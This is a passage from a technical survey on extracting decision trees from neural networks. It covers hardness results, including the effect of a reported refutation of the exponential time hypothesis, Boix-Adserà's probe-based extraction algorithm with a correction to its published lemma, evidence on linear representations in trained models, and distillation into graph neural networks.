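We can also write the function as a neural network with one hidden ReLU neuron for each edge. The neuron adds up all the copies of its two endpoints' bits, including the originals, then subtracts the original bits of all the other vertices and the constant 2ℓ + 1. The result is 1 if the input represents that edge and all the copies are 1. Otherwise it is at most 0, so the neuron outputs 0. The function is the sum of the neurons' outputs. The example graph needs 150 hidden neurons, and anyone can read the edges from their weights. A distiller can see the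 whole network, but if it could always turn such networks into the smallest tree, it would solve vertex cover.

A distiller with weight access can avoid this obstacle only if the source class excludes such cases or the distribution is restricted. For example, if the network's activations are assumed to represent the clauses of a small tree, a polynomial-time algorithm is possible for uniform inputs.

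Accepting a slightly larger tree also helps in this example. The set of all 100 vertices is a cover, and it gives a tree with about 7.5 million nodes, only 19% more than the 6.3 million guaranteed by a cover of 60. But it isn't always enough, because *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the NP-hardness result for query learners to trees that may exceed the smallest size by any constant factor.

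### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Several of these results depend on assumptions about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n bits satisfies a logical formula. In 3-SAT, the formula is an AND of constraints, each an OR of three literals. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the assumption that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Randomized ETH is the same assumption for algorithms that use random numbers.

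OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm, which refutes the randomized version too. As Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), results derived from ETH may still be true, but the proofs that assumed ETH no longer establish them.

Losing randomized ETH as an assumption weakens Koch and colleagues' 2022 paper more than their 2023 paper. The 2022 paper's main theorem is that finding a tree of any size with error 1/d takes time d^Ω(log log s), up to smaller factors in the exponent, even when the learner is given a circuit for the function. That theorem assumes randomized ETH, so it no longer has support. The paper also derives a stronger bound, d^Ω(log s), from a conjecture about how hard Set Cover is to approximate. The conjecture is still open, but the paper's evidence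 for it came from results that assume ETH.

The d^o(k) result for networks that match a junta only on the data is less dependent on ETH. It relies on the hardness of Set Cover, which the same paper lists under a weaker assumption, W[1] ≠ FPT. Under this assumption, no algorithm can find k mutually connected vertices in a graph in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial in the size of the graph, for any function f. Refuting ETH doesn't refute W[1] ≠ FPT, so the result for juntas can rest on the randomized version of that assumption instead.

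The NP-hardness results don't depend on ETH. A polynomial-time query learner that always outputs a tree of size s would give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for SAT. Because that algorithm is randomized, ruling it out requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. For the related problem of shrinking a given tree to the smallest equivalent one, P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

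The 2023 paper also concludes that query learners need exponential time if SAT does. The new algorithms rule out that assumption, known as ETH, but they are only slightly faster than exponential. OpenAI's takes about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, so SAT could still take at least 2^(n^0.99) steps, even for randomized algorithms. Koch and colleagues' reduction turns a SAT problem with n variables into a tree problem with d ≈ n² bits. Under this weaker assumption, a query learner would still need about 2^(d^0.49) steps, compared with roughly 2^(d^0.5) under ETH.

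The refutation doesn't provide a practical way to distill trees either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer.

Under arbitrary distributions, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method is still the best known for query learners that may output a tree of any size. Koch and colleagues conjecture that no query algorithm can run in time d^o(log s), but they have not proved this, even under the remaining assumptions.

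## Extracting a decision tree from a network's internal activations

A learner who sees only a model's outputs often can't tell whether a partial solution can be extended to a correct one. For example, the tree for the four-bit network tests x1 first, but on uniform inputs x1 alone gives no information about the output. Testing x1 becomes useful only once the tree also tests x2 or x3.

Boix-Adserà's main algorithm looks for partial solutions in the network's activations instead. If every clause on a path from the root of a small tree is a simple linear function of the activations, the algorithm can find the tree by extending clauses one literal at a time. For uniform inputs, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which no known query algorithm does.

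### The linear representation assumption

The representation map φ sends an input x to the activations of the network's m internal neurons. Let T be a decision tree that computes the same function as the network. The linear representation assumption says that for every clause S on a path from the root of T, there is a vector of m coefficients w_S, with norm (length) at most τ, such that

w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x.

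Here AND_S(x) is 1 if all the literals in S are true and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each neuron's activation by a fixed coefficient and adding the results gives the truth value of the clause. We call such a weighted sum a readout.

For example, suppose the four-bit network has four internal neurons:

- a₁ always outputs 1
- a₂ copies x1
- a₃ outputs x2 − x1, or 0 if that is negative, so it is 1 exactly when "not x1 and x2" is true
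- a₄ outputs x1 − x3, or 0 if that is negative, so it is 1 exactly when "x1 and not x3" is true

The network's output is a₃ + a₄. All seven clauses of the tree have readouts:

| Clause | Readout | Norm of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| empty clause | a₁ | 1 |
| x1 | a₂ | 1 |
| not x1 | a₁ − a₂ | √2 |
| not x1 and x2 | a₃ | 1 |
| not x1 and not x2 | a₁ − a₂ − a₃ | √3 |
| x1 and not x3 | a₄ | 1 |
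| x1 and x3 | a₂ − a₄ | √2 |

The assumption therefore holds with τ = √3. The bound on the norm rules out readouts that use huge coefficients to amplify a faint trace of a clause. Multiplying all activations by 10 would divide τ by 10 without changing anything important, so the relevant quantity is the product τB, where B is the largest possible norm of φ(x). In the example B is also √3, so τB = 3.

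It is enough to assume that the leaves have readouts, because the clause of an internal node is the sum of the clauses of the leaves below it. For example, "x1" is the sum of "x1 and x3" and "x1 and not x3". Adding those leaves' readouts gives a readout for the internal node, and its norm is at most the number of leaves times the largest norm of a leaf's readout.

The assumption also requires the network to have at least as many neurons as the tree has leaves. This is because exactly one leaf's clause is true on any input, so no leaf's clause is a linear combination of the others. The assumption therefore excludes the 20-neuron network for 20-bit parity, whose tree has about a million leaves, and the 150-neuron network from the vertex cover proof, whose smallest tree has more than six million.

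*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between features that a linear function can read from the activations and features that the network uses to produce its output. The algorithm needs only the first kind, so although the tree it extracts matches the network's behavior, it may not describe how the network arrives at its answers.

### Phase 1: growing clauses

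The algorithm has no access to the tree, so it tests candidate clauses with a linear probe, which checks whether a given function has an accurate readout with norm at most τ. The probe draws uniform random inputs, runs the network to compute φ on each, and looks for the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error between the readout and the function. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard methods solve it efficiently. The number of inputs the probe needs is polynomial in τB and in the required precision, and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. The distiller generates these inputs itself, so they require computing time but no collected data.

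For a clause with k literals, the probe accepts if some readout has a mean squared error of at most 2^(−2k−5), and rejects if every readout has an error of at least twice that. In between, it may do either. (The published algorithm uses a larger tolerance, which is a mistake explained below.) Phase 1 works as follows:

1. Start with the empty clause as the only candidate.
2. Probe every candidate of the current length.
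3. Extend each clause that passes by one literal in every possible way. The results are the candidates of the next length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates have R literals, where R is the depth of the tree. Keep the candidates of every length, including those that failed their probe.

In the four-bit example, R is 2. The empty clause passes, since a₁ reads it out exactly. Its extensions are the eight single literals, of which the probe accepts "x1" and "not x1". The best readout of x2 is exact when x1 is 0 but outputs 1/2 when x1 is 1, so its mean squared error is 1/8, and the same is true of x3. No neuron depends on x4, so its error is 1/4. The limit for one literal is 1/64, so the probe rejects the other six literals.

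Phase 1 then extends "x1" and "not x1" by each of the six literals on the other three bits, which gives 12 two-literal clauses, and then stops. It has used nine probes and kept 21 of the 33 possible clauses with at most two literals as candidates. With 100 input bits instead of four, it would keep 597 of 20,001.

If every probe is correct, the candidates include every clause of the tree. The empty clause is a candidate. Any clause of the tree that is a candidate has an exact readout, so it passes its probe and its two children become candidates. The distiller can set each probe's failure probability low enough that all the probes are correct with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

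Some clauses that aren't in the tree may pass. They add to the running time but can't cause a wrong answer, because phase 2 scores trees only by how well they match the network.

### Phase 2: assembling the tree

Phase 2 gives each candidate clause S a value v_S, which measures how the clause correlates with the network's output f on the distribution D:

v_S = Pr[S is true and f = 1] − Pr[S is true and f = 0]

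The probability that a tree agrees with the network minus the probability that it disagrees is 1 − 2 × error. A leaf at S that outputs 1 contributes v_S to this difference, because it agrees with the network when f is 1 and disagrees when f is 0. A leaf that outputs 0 contributes −v_S. If every leaf has the better output, the difference is the sum of |v_S| over the leaves, so the best tree is the one with the largest sum.

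Dynamic programming finds this tree, working from the longest clauses to the shortest. For each clause and each possible number of nodes, it computes the best subtree of that size rooted at that clause. That subtree is either a leaf or a test of one more bit, followed by the best subtrees for the two longer clauses. The same method finds the smallest tree for a set of examples, but takes time 2^O(d) because there are 3^d clauses on d bits. Phase 2 avoids this by applying the method only to the candidates.

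On uniform inputs, the 21 candidates in the example have these values:

| Clauses | Value |
|---|---|
| "not x1 and x2", "x1 and not x3" | 1/4 |
| "not x1 and not x2", "x1 and x3" | −1/4 |
| "x2", "not x3" | 1/4 |
| "not x2", "x3" | −1/4 |
| the other 13 | 0 |

A leaf at "x1" has value 0, but testing x3 there gives two leaves with value 1/4 each, for a total of 1/2. Testing x2 at "not x1" also gives 1/2. Testing x1 at the root therefore has value 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which means no errors, while testing x2 or x3 there gives only 1/2. The algorithm returns the correct tree, with x1 at the root, even though "x1" and "not x1" both have value 0 as leaves.

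The values depend on the distribution. If nine inputs in ten have x1 = 0, the two-literal clauses have values of 0.45 and −0.45 on the x1 = 0 side and 0.05 and −0.05 on the other, but the correct tree still has a total of 1.

The distiller has to estimate the values from samples. Boix-Adserà's proof estimates each one to within ε/s, where s is the number of nodes, so the total for any tree is off by at most ε. The tree with the highest estimated total then has an error at most ε above the best tree's. With 100 input bits, the four-bit rule, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the usual bounds require about ten million samples.

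Far fewer samples are enough if the distiller uses the same set of samples for every clause. The estimated total for a tree then depends only on how often the tree agrees with the network on that set, so phase 2 returns a tree that agrees on every sample. Only about 80 million trees over 100 bits have at most seven nodes. By the counting argument for finite classes, with about 2,100 samples it is unlikely that any tree with an error above 1% agrees with the network on all of them.

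Phase 1 doesn't use the network's output, and phase 2 doesn't require a tree that matches the network perfectly. If the activations represent the clauses of a tree that agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, the algorithm finds a tree that is at most ε worse than that one.

### Why few clauses can pass

The running time depends on how many clauses pass their probes. If most of them did, phase 1 would be no faster than trying every clause. A counting lemma rules this out, because each set of k bits takes up a separate share of the activations' limited total strength.

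The proof uses parities. The parity χ_A(x) of a set A of bits is 1 if an even number of the bits in A are 1, and −1 otherwise. Every function of d bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way, called its Fourier expansion. The weight of χ_A in a function g is the average of g(x)·χ_A(x) over uniformly random inputs, and the squares of all the weights add up to the average of g(x)².

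A literal is (1 − χ_i)/2 or (1 + χ_i)/2, and a clause is the product of its literals. For example:

"x1 and not x3" = (1 − χ₁)/2 × (1 + χ₃)/2 = 1/4 − χ₁/4 + χ₃/4 − χ₁₃/4

A clause with k literals has 2^k terms, each with weight ±2^(−k). Exactly one of them, the top term, is the parity of all k bits. Clauses on different sets of k bits have different top terms.

Boix-Adserà proves the lemma with determinants, but there is a shorter proof:

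1. Suppose a clause S on the set of bits A has a readout with mean squared error at most 2^(−2k−4). The squared weights of the error add up to its mean square, so no single weight can exceed 2^(−k−2), a quarter of the size of the top term. The readout's own weight on χ_A is therefore at least ¾·2^(−k) in size.
2. The readout is w_S · φ(x), so its weight on χ_A is w_S · u_A, where u_A is the vector of weights that χ_A has in the m neurons' activations. Since w_S has norm at most τ, u_A must have norm at least ¾·2^(−k)/τ.
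3. Over all sets A, the squared norms of the vectors u_A add up to the average of ‖φ(x)‖², which is at most B². At most (16/9)·4^k·(τB)² sets can therefore have a vector this long.
4. Each set of k bits has 2^k clauses, one for each choice of negations. In total, at most (16/9)·8^k·(τB)² clauses can have such readouts.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of input bits or neurons. With τB = 10, at most about 91,000 clauses with three literals can pass, even though 1,000 input bits allow 1.3 billion such clauses. Each clause that passes has fewer than 2d extensions, so over the whole search, phase 1 keeps at most about 8^R·d·(τB)²/2 candidates.

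This does not contradict the result that networks can store far more features than they have neurons, because that result assumes few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that on the order of a²·log M neurons are enough to store M features with accurate linear readouts, if at most a of the features are active at once. Clauses on uniform inputs are not this sparse. With 200 input bits, every input makes exactly 19,900 of the 79,600 two-literal clauses true.

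### A mistake in the published lemma

The lemma in Boix-Adserà's paper allows a mean squared error of up to 2^(−k−2), but its proof requires the *root* mean squared error to be at most 2^(−k−2). This means a mean squared error of at most 2^(−2k−4), the limit used above. The lemma is false with the printed limit, because a readout can meet that limit while omitting the top term.

Suppose there are 200 input bits, and the activations are the constant 1 and the 200 single-bit parities. The readout 1/4 − χ₁/4 + χ₃/4 matches "x1 and not x3" except for the missing term χ₁₃/4. Its mean squared error is 1/16, which is exactly the printed limit for k = 2. Every clause with two literals has a readout like this, with τ² = 3/16, and ‖φ(x)‖² is always 201. The printed lemma says that there can be at most

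2^(3k+4) × τ² × 201 = 1,024 × 3/16 × 201 = 38,592

such clauses, but there are 79,600. The mismatch gets worse with more input bits, because the number of clauses grows as d² and the bound only as d. These activations aren't exotic either. A network that copies its inputs into its first layer and has a constant neuron can produce the same readouts, with somewhat different coefficients.

The published algorithm uses tolerances based on the printed lemma. With these tolerances, it would still find the right tree, but the search could become far too large. For example, if the activations are the parities of at most two bits, every clause with three literals passes. Le and Weber quote the lemma with the same limit.

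The corrected limit fixes the problem. The top term contributes 4^(−k) to the mean square of a clause, so any limit smaller than this by a constant factor rules out readouts that omit the term. Each probe now needs more inputs because it has to measure smaller errors. At five literals, the tolerance drops from 1/256 to 1/32,768. But the number of inputs is polynomial in 1/tolerance, which is now on the order of 4^k, or (2^k)². The running time therefore remains polynomial in 2^r for trees of depth r, and the main theorem still holds.

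### What the algorithm guarantees

The theorem applies to networks that compute some tree of size s and depth r and satisfy the linear representation assumption for that tree. Each evaluation of the network or its activations counts as one step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a tree with size at most s, depth at most r, and error at most ε.

- **For an arbitrary distribution D**, the running time is polynomial in d, m, s, 2^r, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B. The number of samples from D is polynomial in s, 1/ε, log(d/δ) and log(τB).
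- **For uniform inputs**, the running time is polynomial in d, m, s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B, with no dependence on 2^r.

A tree can be much deeper than the logarithm of its size, so the factor 2^r matters. For example, a tree with 1,001 nodes can be a single chain of 500 tests, each with a leaf attached. Its depth is 500, and no computer could carry out 2^500 steps.

On uniform inputs, the algorithm can ignore the deep part of the tree. An input reaches any particular node at depth R with probability 2^(−R), and there are at most s such nodes, so cutting the tree off at depth R changes the output on at most a fraction s·2^(−R) of inputs. To keep this fraction within ε, R only has to be about log₂(s/ε), which makes 2^R about s/ε. For s = 1,001 and ε = 0.01, searching to depth 17 is enough. The guarantee is polynomial but impractical at this size, because the bound on the number of candidates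 still contains the factor 8^17, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

Under an arbitrary distribution, most inputs might go all the way down the chain. The algorithm then needs the long clauses, but its probes can't test them. A clause with 50 literals is true on fewer than one in 10¹⁵ uniform inputs, so a probe with a feasible number of inputs can't distinguish the clause from a function that is always 0. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether some other algorithm could avoid the factor 2^r under the same assumption.

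The vertex cover proof doesn't contradict the theorem for arbitrary distributions. In the proof's hard cases, the tree's depth r is at least the size of the smallest vertex cover, so 2^r is at least exponential in that size.

The algorithm doesn't need any samples from D if it can run for time polynomial in 2^r. Suppose two trees of depth r disagree on some input. That input reaches one leaf in each tree, and together the two paths fix at most 2r bits, so the trees also disagree on every other input with the same values for those bits. These inputs make up at least 4^(−r) of all inputs. So if the distiller runs phase 2 on uniform inputs with ε below 4^(−r), the tree it finds must match the network everywhere. This agrees with the earlier result that perfect distillation on a finite input space never requires data. Samples from D are still useful if the network doesn't compute a tree exactly.

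### Compared with methods that don't need the assumption

For uniform inputs, the main alternative is the nearly polynomial query algorithm from the previous section, which Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) present in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*. Its full running time is about d²·(s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)), so the exponent grows as ε shrinks. For ε = 1/s, the time is about d²·s^O(log s). *Open Problem* (2022) asks for a query algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, s and 1/ε. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 bound.

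Boix-Adserà's algorithm achieves the polynomial bound, but it doesn't solve the open problem, because it needs access to the network's activations and relies on an assumption about them. The algorithm by Blanc and colleagues works on any model, even one that isn't close to any small tree. It finds a tree of size s whose error is within ε of the lowest possible for that size.

For arbitrary distributions, Boix-Adserà compares the new algorithm with learning from random examples, which is conjectured to take time d^Ω(r). Queries alone can do better for shallow trees. A tree of depth r tests at most 2^r − 1 different bits, and a query learner can find the relevant ones with the binary search used for juntas. Until it has found them all, redrawing the other bits changes the output with probability at least 2^(−r), so this step takes time polynomial in d and 2^r. The learner can then skip phase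 1 and run phase 2 on all 2^O(r²) clauses of at most r literals over the relevant bits.

The assumption therefore reduces the dependence on depth from 2^O(r²) to 2^O(r). This hardly matters at depth 5. A tree of that depth tests at most 31 different bits, which can form about six million clauses of up to five literals, few enough for a computer to check them all. The difference is much larger at depth 10. If all 1,023 tests use different bits, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ clauses of up to ten literals. With τB = 10, phase 1 would keep at most about 6 × 10¹³. That is still a lot, but it is a worst-case bound, and the true number depends on how many clauses the network represents.

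### Why the assumption must hold away from the data

The probes use uniform inputs even when the goal is accuracy on some other distribution D, because the counting lemma would fail on samples from D. Suppose all 100 input bits are always equal under D. A single neuron that copies x1 is then a perfect readout for "x2 and x7" and for every other clause without negations, including more than 75 million clauses with five literals. On uniform inputs these clauses are all different functions, and the lemma limits how many of them the activations can represent.

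The drawback is that the readouts have to work on inputs unlike any in the network's training data. For example, if the input bits are the pixels of a black-and-white image, a uniformly random input looks like static. A network trained on photographs might represent a clause perfectly on photographs but badly on static. The probe would then reject the clause, and phase 1 would never reach the longer clauses that extend it.

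Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it names the model, the place in the network, the feature and the distribution of inputs. They count Boix-Adserà's theorem among the results that hold only where the linear representation hypothesis holds. In the theorem, the features are the clauses of one tree, and they are read from all the internal neurons together. The theorem's formal assumption covers every possible input, so evidence from natural inputs alone can't confirm that assumption.

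Boix-Adserà also defines an approximate version of the assumption, which allows a small mean squared error under a given distribution, and notes that the guarantee could extend to it. For phase 1, the distribution is uniform, and the error has to be within the probe's tolerance of 2^(−2k−5) for a clause with k literals. With four literals, the tolerance is 1/8,192. A readout that always gives 0 already has an error of only 1/16, because the clause is true on just 1/16 of inputs. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a network represents a clause, unless the error is small compared with 4^(−k).

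## Whether trained networks meet the linear representation assumption

The extraction algorithm is useful only if training produces networks whose activations represent the clauses of a tree. Boix-Adserà tested this by training networks on random decision trees and then running a version of the algorithm on the trained networks.

### Recovering random trees

Boix-Adserà used five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5, with 100-bit inputs, and trained a five-layer ResNet for each tree. A ResNet is a network in which layers add their results to their inputs. The training data were 100,000 uniformly random examples, or a million at depth 5, with no label errors.

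For each clause length, the code keeps a set number of clauses whose readouts have the lowest error, whereas the algorithm in the theorem accepts every clause whose readout meets fixed limits on error and norm. The code fits each readout to 1,000 random inputs and measures the error on 10,000 others.

| Depth | Clauses kept per length | Accuracy of the five extracted trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible clauses |
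|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 for all five | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 for all five | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 for all five | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.94 to 1.00 | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97 for one, 1.00 for four | 539,362 | 0.02% |

We would expect an accuracy of 0.97 at depth 5 if the search missed a single test at the lowest level. Each node at that level receives one input in 16, and a leaf in place of the test would be wrong on half of those inputs.

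The evidence for the assumption is that the tree's own clauses almost always ranked in the top 1,000, among more than 100,000 candidates at the longer lengths. The small number of probes is not itself evidence, because keeping only 1,000 clauses per length limits the search to at most 602,001 probes at depth 5, whatever the network represents.

The poor results with 10 clauses have different causes at different depths. A full tree of depth 5 has 16 nodes at its lowest level of tests, so a search that keeps 10 clauses must miss at least six of them. This limits the accuracy to about 81% even if every probe is perfect. A tree of depth 4 has at most eight such nodes, so keeping 10 clauses would be enough if the tree's own clauses ranked first. Evidently they did not, either because the network represented other clauses just as well or because 1,000 inputs were too few to fit the readouts accurately.

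A ranking also can't establish that the readouts meet the theorem's limits on error and norm. A clause can rank near the top with an error far above the tolerance, and Boix-Adserà reports neither the errors nor the norms. The cutoff also changes the guarantee, because it fixes the running time but can make the search miss part of the tree.

Comparing against all 2.5 billion possible clauses overstates the saving. Using queries to find the relevant bits leaves at most about six million clauses, and 539,000 is 9% of them.

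The test conditions were favorable. A small tree generated the data, and the probes used the same uniform distribution as the training examples, so the experiments did not test the readouts on inputs from a different distribution. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments beyond such synthetic settings to future work.

### Why training might make clauses readable

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, give a theoretical reason to expect readable clauses. They study networks with one hidden layer that learn a junta of P bits from uniform inputs by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. In their proof, training adjusts the hidden neurons first and then the weights that combine them into an output.

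In the limit of a very wide network and very many input bits, the hidden neurons respond only to the P relevant bits. Each of the 2^P possible settings of these bits produces its own vector of activations, and the proof shows that these vectors are linearly independent after the first stage. We can then choose coefficients that give any desired output at each setting, so every function of the P bits, including every clause on them, has an exact readout.

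The norm of the coefficients depends on how close the vectors are to being linearly dependent. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products, which is positive exactly when the vectors are linearly independent. A clause with k literals is true at 2^(P−k) of the settings, and its readout needs a norm of at most √(2^(P−k)/λ). The total number of input bits, d, doesn't appear in this bound.

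In an untrained network, the norm must grow quickly with d. By the Fourier argument behind the counting lemma, an exact readout of a five-literal clause must include the parity of its five bits with weight 1/32. With 100 input bits there are 75,287,520 sets of five bits, and random initial weights favor none of them. Each set's parity therefore has at most one part in 75 million of the activations' total squared strength, B². This makes τB at least √75,287,520/32, or about 271. With 1,000 input bits, the bound is about 90,000. Training on a junta concentrates the strength on the few parities that involve only relevant bits.

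The theorem covers functions with the "merged-staircase property", which means we can order the parities in the function's Fourier expansion so that each one adds at most one new bit. A function built from χ₁, χ₁₂ and χ₁₂₃ has the property, but χ₁₂₃ alone does not, because it introduces three bits at once. Without the property, the hidden neurons' weights on some relevant bits stay at zero, and the network can't learn the function from a number of examples proportional to d.

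The property is enough for almost every choice of weights in the expansion, but not for all. There are finitely many Boolean functions of P bits, so any of them could be an exception. The four-bit rule is an exception even though its parities χ₂, χ₃, χ₁₂ and χ₁₃ have the property. The rule stays the same if we swap x2 and x3 and then flip x1, x2 and x3. Training in this limit preserves that symmetry, which keeps every hidden neuron's weight on x1 at zero.

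The constants are also far from practical. The main proof uses a polynomial activation function of degree 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for three bits. An extension covers smooth activation functions under a further technical condition. Since real networks only approximate the limit, the theory supports the approximate version of the assumption more than the exact one. It also gives no usable value of τ for a five-layer ResNet.

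If training made every clause on the relevant bits equally readable, a distiller would learn little from the activations that it couldn't learn from queries. The depth-4 results suggest that this didn't happen in the experiment's networks. A full tree of depth 4 can test 15 different bits, which form 3,640 clauses with three literals. Keeping 200 clauses was enough, so if the trees tested anywhere near 15 bits, their own clauses must have ranked above most of the others.

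### Accurate probes with inaccurate readouts

Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees are almost certainly too simple to replace a whole language model, which memorizes a great deal of information. But language models provide most of the evidence on whether networks trained on natural data store intermediate results linearly. Lee and colleagues count 447 papers from 2025 alone that use the term "linear representation hypothesis".

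Many of these studies fit a linear classifier to the activations and report how often it is right. The theorem requires the readout itself to be close to 0 or 1, not just on the correct side of a threshold. For example, if a network's activations are x1, x2 and a constant, the test "x1 + x2 > 1.5" identifies the clause "x1 and x2" with 100% accuracy. But the best linear readout of the clause has a mean squared error of 1/16, which is 32 times the tolerance of 1/512 for two literals. So a classifier can be perfect even when the approximate assumption fails. Accuracy also doesn't measure the norm of the classifier's coefficients.

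The same gap appears in features that need more than one dimension. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If the seven points are evenly spaced, a linear classifier can separate Monday from the other six days perfectly, but the best linear readout of "it is Monday" from the circle's two coordinates explains only a third of the variance. The theorem could still apply, because its readouts use all internal neurons, and some of them might represent Monday separately from the circle.

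Evidence about simple features doesn't necessarily extend to clauses, which are combinations of them. For example, one network that Lee and colleagues discuss learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy, but they could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, even though a piece's color follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

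How often a fact appears in the training data can also matter. The survey describes experiments in which linear relations appeared for pairs that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their CEOs. If clauses behave similarly, the deepest ones in a tree will be the hardest to read because they are true for the fewest inputs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models almost certainly do not encode all features as linear directions, but that linear directions approximate some features well. The theorem's assumption falls between these two claims, since it requires every clause of one particular tree to be linearly readable.

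### Readouts that fail on new inputs

The exact assumption covers every possible input. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well readouts carry over to new contexts in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The classifier worked on held-out questions, but after a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones.

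The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the classifier's training data to make it more robust. They replayed conversations in which a model discusses its own consciousness or describes itself as a god. The new classifier's scores reversed again for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions.

A single readout might still work if it were fitted to all of these contexts, but success on one range of inputs, even a deliberately widened one, is weak evidence about others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found a similar problem across data sets. Classifiers that detected correct answers on one question-answering task generally failed on others, except in some cases where the classifiers for the two tasks had coefficient vectors pointing in similar directions.

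Even the approximate assumption requires errors to be small on uniformly random inputs. For a language model, those inputs would be random strings of tokens, but these experiments used questions and conversations.

### Reading a feature and using it

A feature can be readable without affecting the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered words' categories from four models with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. In one of these models, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the directions that encode the categories often affected the model's predictions only weakly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller features. The features most aligned with the probe were not necessarily those that influenced the model's behavior. These results don't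 count against the assumption, since the algorithm only has to read the clauses.

A probe that succeeds through a coincidence in the data may fail as soon as the coincidence disappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that actually detects how common a word is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorizing individual words. Phase 1 avoids this problem by probing on uniform inputs.

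Evidence that a model uses a feature doesn't guarantee that a linear readout exists either. Steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations and observe how the output changes, can show that a feature corresponds to a direction. But Garg and colleagues prove that reading features out accurately with a linear decoder takes more neurons than storing them as directions. Ignoring constants, for a million features with at most ten active at once, about 115 neurons are enough for a nonlinear decoder, but a linear one needs about 500.

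*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a related case in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect. A network that computes a decision tree could likewise use clauses that probes barely detect, although a readable copy might exist elsewhere in the network.

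A distiller can check the extracted tree by comparing it with the network on fresh inputs. If the two agree on all 300 random samples from D, the distiller can be 95% confident that the tree's error is below 1%, whether or not the assumption holds. If they often disagree, the network may not meet the assumption, or it may not compute a small tree.

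## Distilling graph algorithms into graph neural networks

A decision tree can't repeat a step, so it is a poor target for a network that has learned an algorithm with a loop. Le and Weber keep Boix-Adserà's two-phase method but change the target class to graph neural networks, which have the loop built in. The distiller then only has to find the rule that the loop repeats.

A graph neural network stores data at each vertex of a graph and updates it in rounds, using the data of the vertex's neighbors. Many graph algorithms work the same way. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, for example, finds shortest paths by repeatedly replacing each vertex's estimated distance with the best estimate available through a neighbor. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls this match "algorithmic alignment". A graph neural network has to learn only the update step, whereas an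 ordinary network has to learn the whole loop. The paper compares the two on summing the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects. In a simplified setting where each part of the network trains separately, its bound on the number of training examples needed is on the order of ℓ² times larger for the ordinary network.

### A small rule with no small tree

In Le and Weber's local-iteration algorithms, each of n vertices holds one bit. In each of l rounds, every vertex computes a new bit from its neighbors' current bits using a rule g, which may also depend on the graph and on the vertex's number. The rule is a decision tree of size s and depth r. The whole algorithm, written A^l[g], outputs the bit at vertex n after the last round.

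The algorithm in the paper's example decides whether a path of at most two edges connects vertices 1 and n. Vertex 1 starts with the bit 1 and all others with 0. In each of two rounds, a vertex switches to 1 if any neighbor has a 1. With four vertices and the edges 1–3 and 3–4, the bits go from 1000 to 1010 to 1011. Vertex 4 ends with a 1, so the answer is yes.

An ordinary decision tree for this problem must test edges one at a time. Suppose every edge in the graph touches vertex 1 or vertex n. A leaf can output no only if the tests leading to it show that the edge 1–n is missing and that each of the other n − 2 vertices lacks at least one of its two possible edges. That takes at least n − 1 tests, so at most a fraction 2^(−(n−1)) of these graphs can reach any one such leaf. The correct output is no for a fraction ½·(3/4)^(n−2) of these graphs, so the tree needs at least (3/2)^(n−2) leaves,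 or about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 100 vertices.

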